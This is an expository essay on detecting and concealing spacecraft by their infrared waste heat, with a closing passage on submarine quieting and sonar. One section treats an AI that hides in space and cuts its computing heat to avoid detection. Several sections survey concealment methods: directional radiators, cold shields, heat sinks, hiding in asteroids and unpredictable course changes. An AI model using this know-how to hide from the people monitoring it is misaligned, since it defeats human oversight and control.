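JWST gets this sensitivity by looking at a tiny part of the sky for a long time. Its field of view in the asteroid search was at most about 113 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the whole sky contains about 42 million fields of that size. According to ToughSF, astronomers usually quote a telescope's sensitivity for a 10,000-second exposure, which is nearly three hours. With exposures that long, one telescope would take about 13,000 years to cover the sky, and covering it every day would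 require about 4.9 million telescopes.

However, a seeker can give up some range for a much faster scan. When background noise dominates, the faintest detectable flux falls with the square root of the observation time, so the range grows only with the fourth root of that time. Cutting each look from 10,000 seconds to one second therefore shortens the range to a tenth. About 490 copies of JWST could then scan the whole sky every day, ignoring turning time, and would detect a one-megawatt ship out to 0.6 AU, or 89 million kilometres. No country could afford that many today, but a technologically mature seeker could probably overcome the limits of cost and engineering.

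False alarms from random noise would add little difficulty. The sky contains about 530 billion patches one arcsecond square. If noise follows a bell curve and the seeker reports anything above five times its typical fluctuation, each scan gives about 150,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold to seven times reduces that to fewer than one per scan and shortens the detection range by about 15%. Asteroids are a harder problem because they give off real heat. A rock 10 metres across at 200 K emits about 28 kilowatts, as much as a small spacecraft with its engines off. Any telescope that can detect the spacecraft will also detect a vast number of rocks.

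### Engine burns and coasting

A ship is much easier to detect while its main engine is running. ToughSF considers a ship with a one-gigawatt engine that turns 70% of its power into thrust and gives off the other 300 megawatts as heat. It estimates that this ship could be detected from 32.5 AU away during a burn, which is most of the way to Pluto. With the engine off, the ship gives off 25 to 35 kilowatts, most of it reradiated sunlight, and the range drops to between 44 and 52 million kilometres, about a hundredth as far. ToughSF states a detection threshold of 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre, but its distances follow from 10⁻¹⁸, and they would be about a third as long at the stated threshold. ToughSF calls the distances upper limits because they assume that sensors are already pointing at the ship.

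A burn also makes the ship easier to follow afterwards. A coasting ship moves along a predictable orbit, so a seeker who saw the burn knows where to point a telescope later. If the seeker measures the ship's final speed to within one metre per second, the error in its predicted position grows to about 8,600 kilometres after 100 days, which is only 12 arcseconds across the sky from 1 AU away. JWST's field of view is several times wider, so the seeker can observe one field instead of scanning 42 million.

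Unlike a submarine whose pursuers have lost track of it, a spacecraft cannot easily change course unnoticed. It has to expel matter to do so, and a strong burn is likely to be visible. But a network that scans the sky once a day could miss a burn of a few minutes.

### Reactors in Earth orbit

Hafemeister wanted to know whether inspectors could verify a ban on nuclear power in Earth orbit. He used the measured sensitivity of a US Air Force observatory on Maui, Hawaii, whose largest telescope was 1.6 metres across, to calculate how far away the observatory could detect various heat sources. The table gives his results for two infrared bands. DIPS and RTG are smaller power sources that use the heat of radioactive decay.

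| Source | Heat given off | Radiator temperature | Range, 8–13 micrometres | Range, 3–4 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-100 reactor, running | 2,400 kW | 800 K | 800,000 km | 600,000 km |
| SP-100, 20 hours after shutdown | 27 kW | 270 K | 100,000 km | 6,400 km |
| DIPS | 19 kW | 330 K | 100,000 km | 12,000 km |
| RTG | 4.1 kW | 500 K | 40,000 km | 16,000 km |
| Sphere with 1 m² of surface | 0.3 kW | 270 K | 10,000 km | 700 km |

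The running reactor would be detectable at twice the distance of the Moon. These ranges are far shorter than the one-megawatt example suggests because the Maui telescope's detection threshold in the longer-wavelength band was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre, half a million times the threshold in that example. The telescope was less sensitive because it had a small mirror, observed through warm air and spent only one second on each observation.

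Hafemeister also counted a signal as detected when it equalled the typical noise, a level that noise alone exceeds about one time in six. Requiring a signal five times the noise would mean observing for 25 times as long or from less than half the distance. However, he used only public data and expected military sensors to be better.

His study also shows how heat can reveal a nuclear power source on a satellite. A 300 K surface is much fainter at 4 micrometres than at 10, while an 800 K surface is 5.5 times brighter at 4. A hot radiator therefore stands out at short wavelengths even on a large satellite. An RTG on a satellite with 100 square metres of surface emits only 13% as much heat as the rest of the satellite, but it is about five times as bright between 3 and 4 micrometres. After a reactor has been off for 20 hours, its radiator has cooled to about the temperature of any sunlit satellite.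 A telescope could still detect the satellite, but its infrared glow would not reveal the reactor.

Heat can also show what a satellite is doing. Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues at the University of Melbourne are designing an infrared space telescope to infer thruster firings and power flows from the heat of satellites so distant that each appears as a single point. Hafemeister reports that missile-warning satellites in the 1980s could detect and locate the 100-megawatt plumes of large rockets from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up.

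### The heat of computing

An AI that hides in space has to get rid of the heat from its computers. Physics sets a minimum for one common operation, the erasure of a bit. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. Landauer's principle puts the minimum at

*E* = *k*ᴮ*T* ln 2

where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

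Present computers give off far more heat than the physical minimum. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (Whitelam, 2026) puts the heat from a simple logic operation on an ordinary chip at 10⁴ to 10⁶ *k*ᴮ*T*, or roughly 14,000 to 1.4 million times Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. At Landauer's limit, assuming each operation erases ten bits, they could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹, or three million times as many.

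Ordinary chip designs will not get that far. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that they can become only about 200 times more efficient. Reliable switches need more energy than the bare minimum, and charging the wires between them takes a large share of the power. In the experiments in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), standard memory cells also used more energy than Landauer's limit, even when each erasure had effectively unlimited time. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes much of the excess to discharging the capacitors that hold the bits.

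These are limits of particular designs, though. Whitelam simulated a different kind of device that released 77 *k*ᴮ*T* of heat per bit erased, including heat from its controller, or about 110 times Landauer's limit. It made about one error in 600 attempts. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle release less heat than Landauer's limit.

A one-megawatt computer today performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. With the best ordinary chips, the same work would produce 5 kilowatts of heat, and the six-AU detection range in the earlier example would fall to 0.4 AU. At Landauer's limit, it would produce a third of a watt, and the range would be about 500,000 kilometres, not much further than the Moon. Sunlight would then heat the ship far more than the computer would. Near the Earth, each square metre of the ship facing the Sun can absorb up to 1.4 kilowatts, which the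 ship must then radiate. The ship would look like a small rock, and a seeker would need some other sign that it was a machine.

More efficient chips make a ship harder to detect only if the AI does not use the saved power to compute more. An AI that always used a full megawatt would be as visible as before. A retaliatory weapon waiting for an order probably needs very little computing, so it could benefit much more from efficient chips.

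### Searches for alien waste heat

Astronomers have used the same argument to look for distant civilizations. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced society might surround its star with solar collectors, which would have to give off waste heat in the infrared. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts that Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate collectors, not the solid shell people often imagine. A partial swarm would make a star look normal in visible light but too bright in the infrared.

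Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, looked for such stars in a sample of about five million. In 2024 it announced seven candidates, all small, cool stars (M dwarfs). Their infrared light matched what swarms at 100 to 275 K would emit if they captured 7 to 17% of the star's output. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the stars more closely and found them otherwise ordinary. Those with detailed spectra showed no sign of being young, although stars with warm dust disks usually are.

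For at least two of the candidates, the infrared light comes mainly from a background galaxy. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed the two with JWST and found a distant, dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres the stars themselves supplied only about 2% and 10% of the light. The original survey relied on images from the WISE satellite, which blur together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that radio surveys had already found sources slightly offset from three other candidates, which also suggests background galaxies.

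The original team had expected few such coincidences. It estimated that a star has about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying that close to a galaxy bright enough to mislead WISE, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added infrared light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. They consider 60 too high, since other checks would have removed many of them, but even an eighth of that number would account for all seven candidates.

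Searches of whole galaxies have found nothing either. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared. In tests with artificial waste heat added to the data, the method could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. None of the 129 real galaxies needed waste heat to explain its light. In a typical quiet galaxy without a dominant active nucleus (a bright region around a black hole), the fit ruled out swarms capturing more than about 0.3% of the starlight. The limits are weaker in galaxies with a lot of dust or a strong active nucleus, because both can look like waste heat. All the limits apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 K.

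These surveys can exclude only enormous amounts of heat. In a galaxy as bright as 20 billion Suns, 0.3% of the starlight is the output of 60 million Suns. Even the Hephaistos candidates would each have given off about 10²⁴ watts, a billion billion times as much as the one-megawatt ship. The surveys' failure to detect alien waste heat is therefore no evidence about whether a small spacecraft can hide in our solar system.

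A seeker in the solar system can also avoid the mistake that misled Project Hephaistos, because a nearby ship moves against the stars. The asteroids that JWST found crossed its narrow view in between half an hour and eight hours, so a few more images would show that such an object was not a distant galaxy. They would show whether it was a ship or a rock only if it changed course or was warmer than sunlight could make it.

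## Ways to hide in space in spite of waste heat

A working spacecraft has to give off energy, but a seeker detects it only if some of that energy travels towards the seeker's telescopes, at a wavelength they cover, while they are looking, and arrives strong enough to stand out. A designer can try to keep each of these conditions from being met. Every method has drawbacks, and several work only against a seeker whose position or equipment the hider already knows.

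### Sending the heat in one direction

The ranges for the one-megawatt ship assumed that its heat spreads evenly over the whole sky. A ship can instead radiate away from the enemy. A flat panel with insulation on its back already does this roughly, because it radiates into only half the sky. Mirrors can narrow the beam further, but then the radiator has to be larger. If a mirror could make a beam brighter than the surface it came from, the beam could heat a second surface until it was hotter than the first, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So the beam has at most the brightness of the bare panel and covers fewer directions, and each square metre gets rid of less heat. For a cone whose edge is at an angle θ from its axis,

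radiator area = (area of the flat panel)/sin²θ

share of the sky covered = (1 − cos θ)/2

If the beam's half-angle is 30 degrees, the radiator must be four times as large and the beam covers 6.7% of the sky. A ship that sheds one megawatt at 300 K would need a radiator of about 8,700 square metres. If the seeker has 50 telescopes in random directions from the ship, the chance that at least one is in the beam is 1 − 0.933⁵⁰, or 97%. The ship appears about 15 times brighter to a telescope in the beam than if it radiated evenly, so the telescope can detect it from almost four times as far away.

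A cone of 5 degrees hides the ship better because it covers only 0.19% of the sky, and 50 randomly placed telescopes would catch it 9% of the time. But the radiator must be about 130 times as large as the flat panel, and the seeker can raise the chance of detection back to 97% with about 1,800 telescopes. For narrow beams, doubling the radiator's area forces the seeker to double the number of telescopes. This favours the seeker when there are many ships to find, because each ship needs its own radiator while the same telescopes watch for all of them.

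Telescopes are not scattered at random, and a hider who knows where they are can aim its waste heat between them. According to ToughSF, directional radiators work only if the enemy's sensors sit in one part of the sky, and it describes a scenario in which fleets destroy the outlying sensors when a war begins. But a retaliatory force has to be hidden before the war begins. A telescope that only watches also gives off little heat, so the hider can't be sure it has found them all.

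Directing waste heat away from observers is easier far from the Sun. From 30 AU, about the distance of Neptune, everything within 5 AU of the Sun lies within 10 degrees of the Sun's direction. A ship there can radiate outwards into half the sky without any telescope in the inner solar system seeing the beam. The seeker has to send telescopes out past the ship to see it.

### A cold shield

A ship can also put a cold surface between itself and the observer. *Satellite signature suppression shield* (Eldridge, McKechnie and Hefley, 1994) is a patent for an inflatable cone of plastic film thinly coated with gold or aluminium. Powders inside the cone turn to gas in the Sun's heat and inflate it, and an ultraviolet lamp then hardens it. When its tip points towards the observer, the cone reflects radar and laser beams sideways, and the observer sees mostly a reflection of black sky. The inventors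 expected the shield to reduce a satellite's radar and infrared signatures by a factor of 10 to 100. A hundredfold reduction in infrared would shorten the detection range to a tenth.

The cone has to point at the threat, but it can interfere with the satellite's work. One version therefore mounts the cone on a movable arm, which swings it into place for the 10 to 15 minutes that a threat typically lasts.

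The patent contains no refrigeration, so the cone would settle at whatever temperature the sunlight and the satellite behind it produced. To keep it colder, the ship must pump heat out of it. The least work this takes for each unit of heat is

*W*/*Q* = (*T*ₕ − *T*_c)/*T*_c

where *T*_c is the temperature of the shield and *T*ₕ that of the radiator that finally gets rid of the heat. For a shield at 20 K and a radiator at 300 K, every joule that leaks into the shield takes at least 14 joules of work to remove, and the radiator has to give off all 15. At 3 K, the work rises to 99 joules.

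Each square metre of a surface at 20 K emits only 9 milliwatts, a fifty-thousandth of what it would emit at 300 K. Telescopes equally sensitive at all wavelengths could detect it at only 1/225 of the range. But a 20 K shield of 100 square metres that faces the Sun near the Earth and absorbs 2% of the light takes in 2.7 kilowatts. To keep the shield cold, the ship has to use at least 38 kilowatts for cooling and radiate 41 kilowatts in other directions. The ship becomes nearly invisible from one side and much brighter from the others. Shading a surface takes less power than refrigerating it, and JWST uses a sunshield to help keep its mirrors cold.

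Thomson (2016), in *A Stealth Satellite Sourcebook*, reprints an objection he first made in 1995, which applies to both shields and beams. The stealth methods then known assumed a limited set of sensors looking from expected angles, but a satellite in low orbit passes many kinds of sensor at many angles. His example was object 81214, a piece of debris that optical telescopes followed easily but several sensitive radars could not track at all. One radar measured its cross-section as 0.00003 square metres, smaller than a shirt button. Thomson guessed that it was a stray fibreglass panel.

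### Storing the heat

A ship doesn't have to release heat as soon as it produces it. Liquid hydrogen is a good heat sink because it absorbs about 446 kilojoules per kilogram as it boils, and its boiling point of about 20 K keeps the hull very cold. A ship that produces 10 kilowatts of heat would boil off nearly two tonnes a day, so a year's supply would be about 700 tonnes, enough to fill a sphere 27 metres across.

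ToughSF designed an imaginary stealth ship that works this way and uses liquid helium for the most dangerous parts of the voyage. Helium can cool the hull to about 2 K but absorbs only 20.8 kilojoules per kilogram, so absorbing the same 10 kilowatts would take 42 tonnes a day. The crew could make the hydrogen last longer by letting the gas warm up inside the ship before venting it. ToughSF's figures imply that a kilogram of hydrogen warmed to 300 K absorbs a total of more than 4 megajoules, which cuts consumption to about 200 kilograms a day. The gas then has to expand through a very wide nozzle to cool again before it leaves the ship.

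Near the Earth, sunlight can heat a spacecraft more than its own machinery does. A black hull with ten square metres facing the Sun absorbs nearly 14 kilowatts, which would boil off another 2.6 tonnes of hydrogen a day. A mirrored hull would absorb far less, but the sunlight it reflected could reveal it.

A heat sink eventually runs out, so it only delays detection. ToughSF accepts this but argues that delay can be enough. If a fleet on an eight-month voyage goes unnoticed until the last week, the defender has little time to respond. Delay helps an attacker, but a retaliatory force has to stay hidden for years, so it can rely on a heat sink only if it produces very little heat. If shaded from the Sun, it would use about 7 tonnes of hydrogen a year at 100 watts and about 71 kilograms at one watt.

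### Choosing the wavelength

An object that radiates heat towards a seeker may still stay hidden if the seeker cannot observe the wavelengths it emits. *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a film designed to hide satellites from infrared sensors on the ground. The film emits little in the infrared bands that air lets through, and radiates the satellite's heat between 13 and 25 micrometres, where air absorbs most of it. It also absorbs sunlight in two shorter-wavelength bands, where reflections would otherwise reveal the satellite.

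The film has six layers and is 4.25 micrometres thick. The table gives its measured properties and the results of a simulation of a two-metre cube orbiting at 3,000 kilometres. The last column compares the signal on the ground with the signal from an ordinary satellite surface.

| Wavelength (micrometres) | Main signal | Property of the film | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–1.8 | Reflected sunlight | Absorbs 84% | 18% |
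| 2–2.4 | Reflected sunlight | Absorbs 63% | 40% |
| 3–5 | Heat | Emits 13% as much as a black surface | 25% |
| 8–13 | Heat | Emits 14% as much | 17% |
| 13–25 | Heat | Emits 80% as much | Air absorbs most of it |

These cuts would shorten a ground telescope's range to between 41% and 63% of its original value. In an outdoor test, a camera working at 8 to 13 micrometres read a satellite model as 45.5 °C, the film on it as 21.0 °C and the sky as 20.6 °C. The group also heated the film in a vacuum chamber, under a black surface cooled with liquid nitrogen to simulate the cold of space. With 1,200 watts going into each square metre, the film settled at 81 °C and a plain nickel film at 121 °C, so the camouflage did not stop the film from cooling itself.

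None of this protects a satellite from a telescope in space, where no air blocks the film's emission. At 300 K the film emits 136 watts per square metre between 13 and 25 micrometres, a range in which JWST already observes. A designer could move the emission to another band, but the heat has to leave in some band, and a seeker who watches them all will receive it.

Another way to change the wavelength is to run the radiator cold. ToughSF describes a radiator of hollow plastic tubes, each a millimetre wide, that sheds 10 kilowatts at 30 K. Its 69,000 kilometres of tubing would weigh only 26 tonnes, and it could run indefinitely. ToughSF estimates that a 10-metre telescope would detect it from about 25,000 kilometres away, but this estimate relies on its overly strict rule about background light. The ship still radiates 10 kilowatts, but at wavelengths around 100 micrometres. If telescopes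 at those wavelengths reached the detection threshold in the one-megawatt example, they would detect the ship from 89 million kilometres away. The cold radiator protects the ship because present far-infrared telescopes are not sensitive enough, which is an engineering limit.

The seeker can also look at much longer wavelengths. *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (Foster, Chokshi and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting heat from satellites with the South Pole Telescope, a 10-metre instrument that maps the afterglow of the Big Bang at wavelengths of 1.4 to 3.2 millimetres. Some satellites stood out clearly within a few tens of milliseconds. A warm object emits very little of its heat at these wavelengths, so the detection ranges are short. By the paper's figures, one square metre of surface at 300 K and 1,000 kilometres away gives a signal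 about six times the noise in a single detector after one second.

But cooling helps much less at millimetre wavelengths, where brightness falls roughly in proportion to temperature, while total radiated heat falls with the fourth power of temperature. At these wavelengths, a 20 K shield is still about an eighteenth as bright as a 300 K one.

### Going dormant among the asteroids

A ship can also shut down its machinery. Near the Sun, it would still radiate heat. Foster and colleagues treat working satellites, dead ones and discarded rocket bodies alike, because sunlight keeps them all at roughly 200 to 400 K. A dormant ship is still detectable, but much harder to tell from a rock.

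Hiding inside a real rock is better. A buried machine that produces 100 watts would add only 0.35% to the heat of a 10-metre asteroid at 200 K and warm its surface by about 0.2 degrees on average. A 10-kilowatt machine in a 100-metre asteroid would have the same effect, as would a one-megawatt machine in a one-kilometre asteroid. To detect the machine from this warming, a seeker would have to know the asteroid's natural temperature to a fraction of a degree, and that temperature depends on the rock's colour, shape, spin and surface. The machine has to spread its heat widely, since a warm patch on the night side would reveal it.

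An imitation rock is easier to expose, because sunlight pushes a light object further off course than a heavy one of the same size. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a solid rock 10 metres wide would drift about 170 kilometres from its gravitational path in a year. A hollow ship of the same width with a mass of 100 tonnes would drift about 1,800 kilometres. Seen from 1 AU away, that is 2.5 arcseconds, which a good telescope could easily measure. Ballast would reduce the drift, but the ship would then accelerate more slowly.

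In *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a war in which both sides hide space habitats by painting them black, cutting their power use, radiating heat away from the enemy and mixing them with real asteroids. A serious difficulty, he thinks, is that each side would have charted the other's habitats in peacetime. When the war began, the habitats would fire their engines to change orbit, and the enemy would see the burns and work out the new orbits. Only habitats that the enemy had never charted would be safe, and Millidge thinks those would be easiest to build in the outer solar system, where fewer people are looking.

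A dormant weapon is easier to hide than a habitat. It needs no large crew or factory, and its engine burn reveals it only once retaliation has begun. But it has to reach the rock where it hides without being seen, or someone has to build it there.

An asteroid hides a machine's waste heat best where sunlight keeps it warm, because it then emits more heat of its own. At about 30 AU, a 10-metre asteroid would be near 50 K and emit only about 110 watts, so a 100-watt machine inside would almost double its output. A hider that far out would have to use a larger asteroid or rely on distance to stay hidden.

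### Distance and unpredictable movement

Millidge also wrote the essay arguing that the defender would have the advantage in a war between two mature AI civilizations that each fill a galaxy. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained the argument in a 2026 video. Light takes 2.5 million years to travel between the Andromeda galaxy and the Milky Way, so an attacker in Andromeda who fires a laser at the Milky Way is using information that will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. The attacker could still hit stars, because they move predictably, but could not predict the positions of billions of small habitats scattered on random orbits. Attacking a defender that lived in such habitats would be, in Millidge's words, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender would also keep a hidden force for a second strike.

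*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, accepts the conclusion but objects to the lasers. A beam spreads as it travels, and by the critique's calculation, hitting a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy would take a coherent array of emitters 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres across. Millidge had assumed thousands of kilometres. The formula is correct, but the critique's result is too large. For light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the formula gives about 10¹¹ metres, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is still far more than Millidge assumed.

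The objection makes little difference to hiding. An emitter 1,000 kilometres across would produce a spot about 30 million kilometres in radius. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it would be about 1,000 AU from where the attacker expected it, ignoring gravity. Covering every place it could have reached would take about 30 million shots of that width, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ of the narrow ones.

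The critique is right that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, so a civilization cannot hide its existence by dispersing. It can still hide the positions of its parts. An attacker could measure a galaxy's total glow and estimate how much industry it contains without learning where to aim. If a one-megawatt ship is split into 10,000 machines of 100 watts, each machine is detectable from only a hundredth of the distance that the ship was, so the volume in which a telescope can detect any one of them is a millionth as large.

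Wiblin stresses that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and most of it disappears within one solar system. At 30 AU, it takes a little over eight hours for light from a ship to reach the attacker and for a laser beam to travel back. If the ship changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be only about 30 kilometres from its predicted position after that time, and a guided missile could correct for the change on the way.

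A ship in the solar system can hide by moving only if it changes course gently during a gap in the seeker's observations. A 10-tonne ship can change its speed by one metre per second by releasing about 20 kilograms of cold gas, and if it does this over a day, the gas carries away only about 30 watts. After ten years, the ship would be 315,000 kilometres from its expected position. If JWST looked at that position from 1 AU away, the ship would be well outside its narrow field of view. A seeker that checked the ship's position every month could still keep track of it.

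USA 53, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, escaped observers more than once by changing orbit, according to messages that Thomson reprints. A space shuttle released it on March 1, 1990, and amateur astronomers soon found it, at times brighter than almost every star. A few days later it changed orbit, and they lost it. The Soviet media reported debris and suggested that the satellite had exploded. In October, three European observers noticed an unidentified object about 800 kilometres up, and Ted Molczan, who had organised the search, showed that its orbit matched. The satellite moved again in early November, when bad weather stopped the observations, and the observers lost it again. Years later, Molczan discovered that one of them had recorded it three times in 1996 and 1997 as a faint unknown object. These observers were hobbyists with small telescopes, and a seeker with constant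 coverage would not have had such gaps in its observations.

Far from the Sun, constant coverage requires a very large number of telescopes. At the threshold in the one-megawatt example, a telescope could detect an idle weapon giving off 100 watts at a distance of about 9 million kilometres, or 0.06 AU. Covering a sphere with a radius of 100 AU would take 4.7 billion such telescopes, each looking in every direction at once. Larger mirrors help more than extra telescopes, because range grows in proportion to the mirror's width when background light is the limit. A mirror 6.5 kilometres across, a thousand times as wide as JWST's, could detect the weapon from 60 AU. But with a camera like JWST's, its field of view would be a thousand times narrower, and a single scan of the sky would take more than a million years even at one second per look. To scan as fast as JWST can, the seeker would need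 a camera with about a million times as many pixels.

A mature seeker might build that camera and many such mirrors, since no law of nature prevents it. The hider can respond by using less power. If it cuts its power from 100 watts to one watt, the seeker needs a mirror ten times as wide, with a hundred times the area. Sunlight sets the lower limit, because at 100 AU it still warms each square metre facing the Sun with up to 0.14 watts. At 1,000 AU it is a hundred times weaker.

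At technological maturity, the machines with a good chance of staying hidden are cold, idle, slow to change course or very far away, and the safest are all four. A ship that runs a megawatt of computing or fires a powerful engine in the inner solar system has little chance of hiding from a seeker who watches from many directions and in all bands, unless it can bury itself in a large asteroid. Weapons in the safest positions also take the longest to strike. An order to retaliate takes 14 hours to reach a weapon at 100 AU. At 100 kilometres per second, about six times the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, the weapon then takes almost five years to arrive, and one launched from 1,000 AU takes 47 years.

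## Hearing a submarine: quieting against sonar

Seawater absorbs the heat, light and radio waves that would give away a spacecraft. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of submarine hunting in warming seas, reports that electromagnetic waves travel between a few centimetres and about 100 metres in water. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands, so it is the main signature of a submerged submarine.

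A submarine with a source level of 120 decibels, measured one metre away, radiates only about eight millionths of a watt of sound. Each increase of ten decibels multiplies the power by ten, and an increase of three roughly doubles it. A spacecraft has to shed all its waste heat, but no similar law sets a minimum for a submarine's sound. That sound comes from vibration and turbulence, which engineers can keep reducing, although a moving hull will always disturb the water a little.

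### Where the sound comes from

A nuclear submarine's reactor makes steam to drive the turbines that turn its propeller. In early designs, the pumps that cooled the reactor ran whenever it produced power, and gears slowed the turbines' rotation to suit the propeller. Cote (2003) explains in *The Third Battle*, a history of the US Navy's Cold War contest with Soviet submarines, that these pumps and gears made early nuclear submarines loud all the time. A diesel-electric submarine was loud only when it came near the surface to run its engines and recharge its batteries.

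Each pump, generator and gear vibrates at its own frequencies and produces steady tones. The propeller adds a tone at the rate its blades turn. At higher speeds it also makes bubbles that collapse noisily, and water rushing over the hull adds a hiss spread over many frequencies.

Designers quiet a submarine by isolating the machinery from the hull and reshaping the propeller, and captains do it by going slowly. Much of the rest depends on workmanship. USS *Gurnard*, an American attack submarine of the 1960s, was surprisingly noisy because of many small imperfections in parts that contractors had supplied and the shipyard had not checked well enough. Engineers found nothing wrong with the design.

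### The sonar equation

A passive sonar detects a submarine if

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

with every term in decibels:

- SL, the source level, is the strength of the submarine's sound one metre away.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on the way to the listener.
- NL is the noise level at the receiver.
- AG, the array gain, comes from combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to listen in one direction.
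- PG, the processing gain, comes from filtering and averaging what they pick up.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for the chosen rates of detection and false alarm.

Suppose a submarine's source level is 120 decibels, the noise level is 70, the array gain is 20 and the detection threshold is 5, with no processing gain. The sonar can detect the submarine if the sound loses no more than 120 − 70 + 20 − 5 = 65 decibels on the way. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss at a distance of *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r*, which reaches 65 decibels at about 1.8 kilometres. Quieting the submarine by 6 decibels halves that distance to about 890 metres.

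The table repeats the calculation for other submarines. The source levels are within the ranges that *Climate Change and Military Power* collects from open sources, which may be inaccurate. The last column gives the number of fixed sensors needed to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean.

| Submarine | Source level | Detection range | Fixed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear, 1970s | 160 dB | 180 km | 100 |
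| Soviet nuclear, 1980s | 120 dB | 1.8 km | 1 million |
| Russian nuclear, 2010s | 110 dB | 560 m | 10 million |
| American nuclear, 2010s | 95 dB | 100 m | 320 million |

Real ranges vary far more than this. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed, or between layers of water, spreads mainly sideways and weakens more slowly. Making a submarine six decibels quieter then cuts the range to a quarter instead of a half. Stefanick reports a Chinese navy study which estimated that a large seabed array in the Miyako Strait would detect a slow Chinese submarine's broad hiss at anywhere from 5 to 52 kilometres. Spanning the 250-kilometre strait would take 25 arrays at the shortest range and three at the longest. For an array towed behind a ship, the estimated range was 1 to 3 kilometres.

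### What bounds each side

Stefanick argues that as submarines get quieter and the sea gets noisier, further quieting eventually stops being useful. For the submarine in the last row of the table, another 6 decibels of quieting would cut the range from 100 metres to 50. This would make no difference to a captain hunting with a single attack submarine, but a seeker with a dense network would need at least four times as many sensors. The point at which quieting stops being useful therefore depends on how cheaply the other side can make sensors.

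Much of the noise that hides a submarine comes from ships. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as traffic has grown. In the example, a 10-decibel rise alone would cut the detection range to a third. A war that kept merchant ships in port would remove some of this cover.

The listener can add hydrophones or listen for longer. A gain of 20 decibels takes 100 hydrophones if the noise at each is independent and the submarine's sound reaches all of them in step. But the sea distorts sound randomly, so hydrophones far apart receive different versions of it, and so does one hydrophone at different times. Beyond a certain length of array or recording, the listener can no longer line up the waveforms and has to add up their loudness instead. The listener can then treat the signal only as a hiss, which takes much longer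 to detect.

A listener who knew exactly how the water was changing could correct for some of the distortion. Stefanick describes research on this, but doubts that it will make up for the fall in submarine noise. At technological maturity, a dense network of sensors could measure the water much better than any navy can now, though it would never measure every eddy.

Local conditions can matter more than either side's engineering. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, transmission loss changes by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. In the example, a change of 20 decibels alters the detection range tenfold, so the side that has mapped the water better has a considerable advantage.

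### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

In 1951, engineers laid a test array of hydrophones on the seabed off Eleuthera in the Bahamas. It worked, and by 1958 the US Navy had lined both American coasts with such arrays, in a system called SOSUS. Each original array had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable. The arrays had to be long because submarines are loudest at low frequencies, where the waves are long. A 100-hertz sound has a wavelength of about 15 metres, so a short array cannot resolve its direction.

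SOSUS could detect submarines at long range for two reasons. First, the navy laid the arrays in the deep sound channel, a layer where sound travels more slowly than in the water above and below. Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly, so the channel traps it and carries it across oceans. Second, SOSUS used a technique called LOFAR to search for the steady tones of machinery. A tone is concentrated at one frequency while noise is spread over all of them, so a filter that passes one hertz out of a hundred keeps the whole tone and only a hundredth of the noise. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels.

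In 1961, the arrays tracked USS *George Washington*, an American missile submarine on one of its first patrols, across the Atlantic to the United Kingdom. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine about 6,000 kilometres away as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

SOSUS gave only a search area, which could be very large, and many of its contacts were merchant ships or marine life. It also missed submarines. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, five Soviet submarines reached the Caribbean region before American ships detected them.

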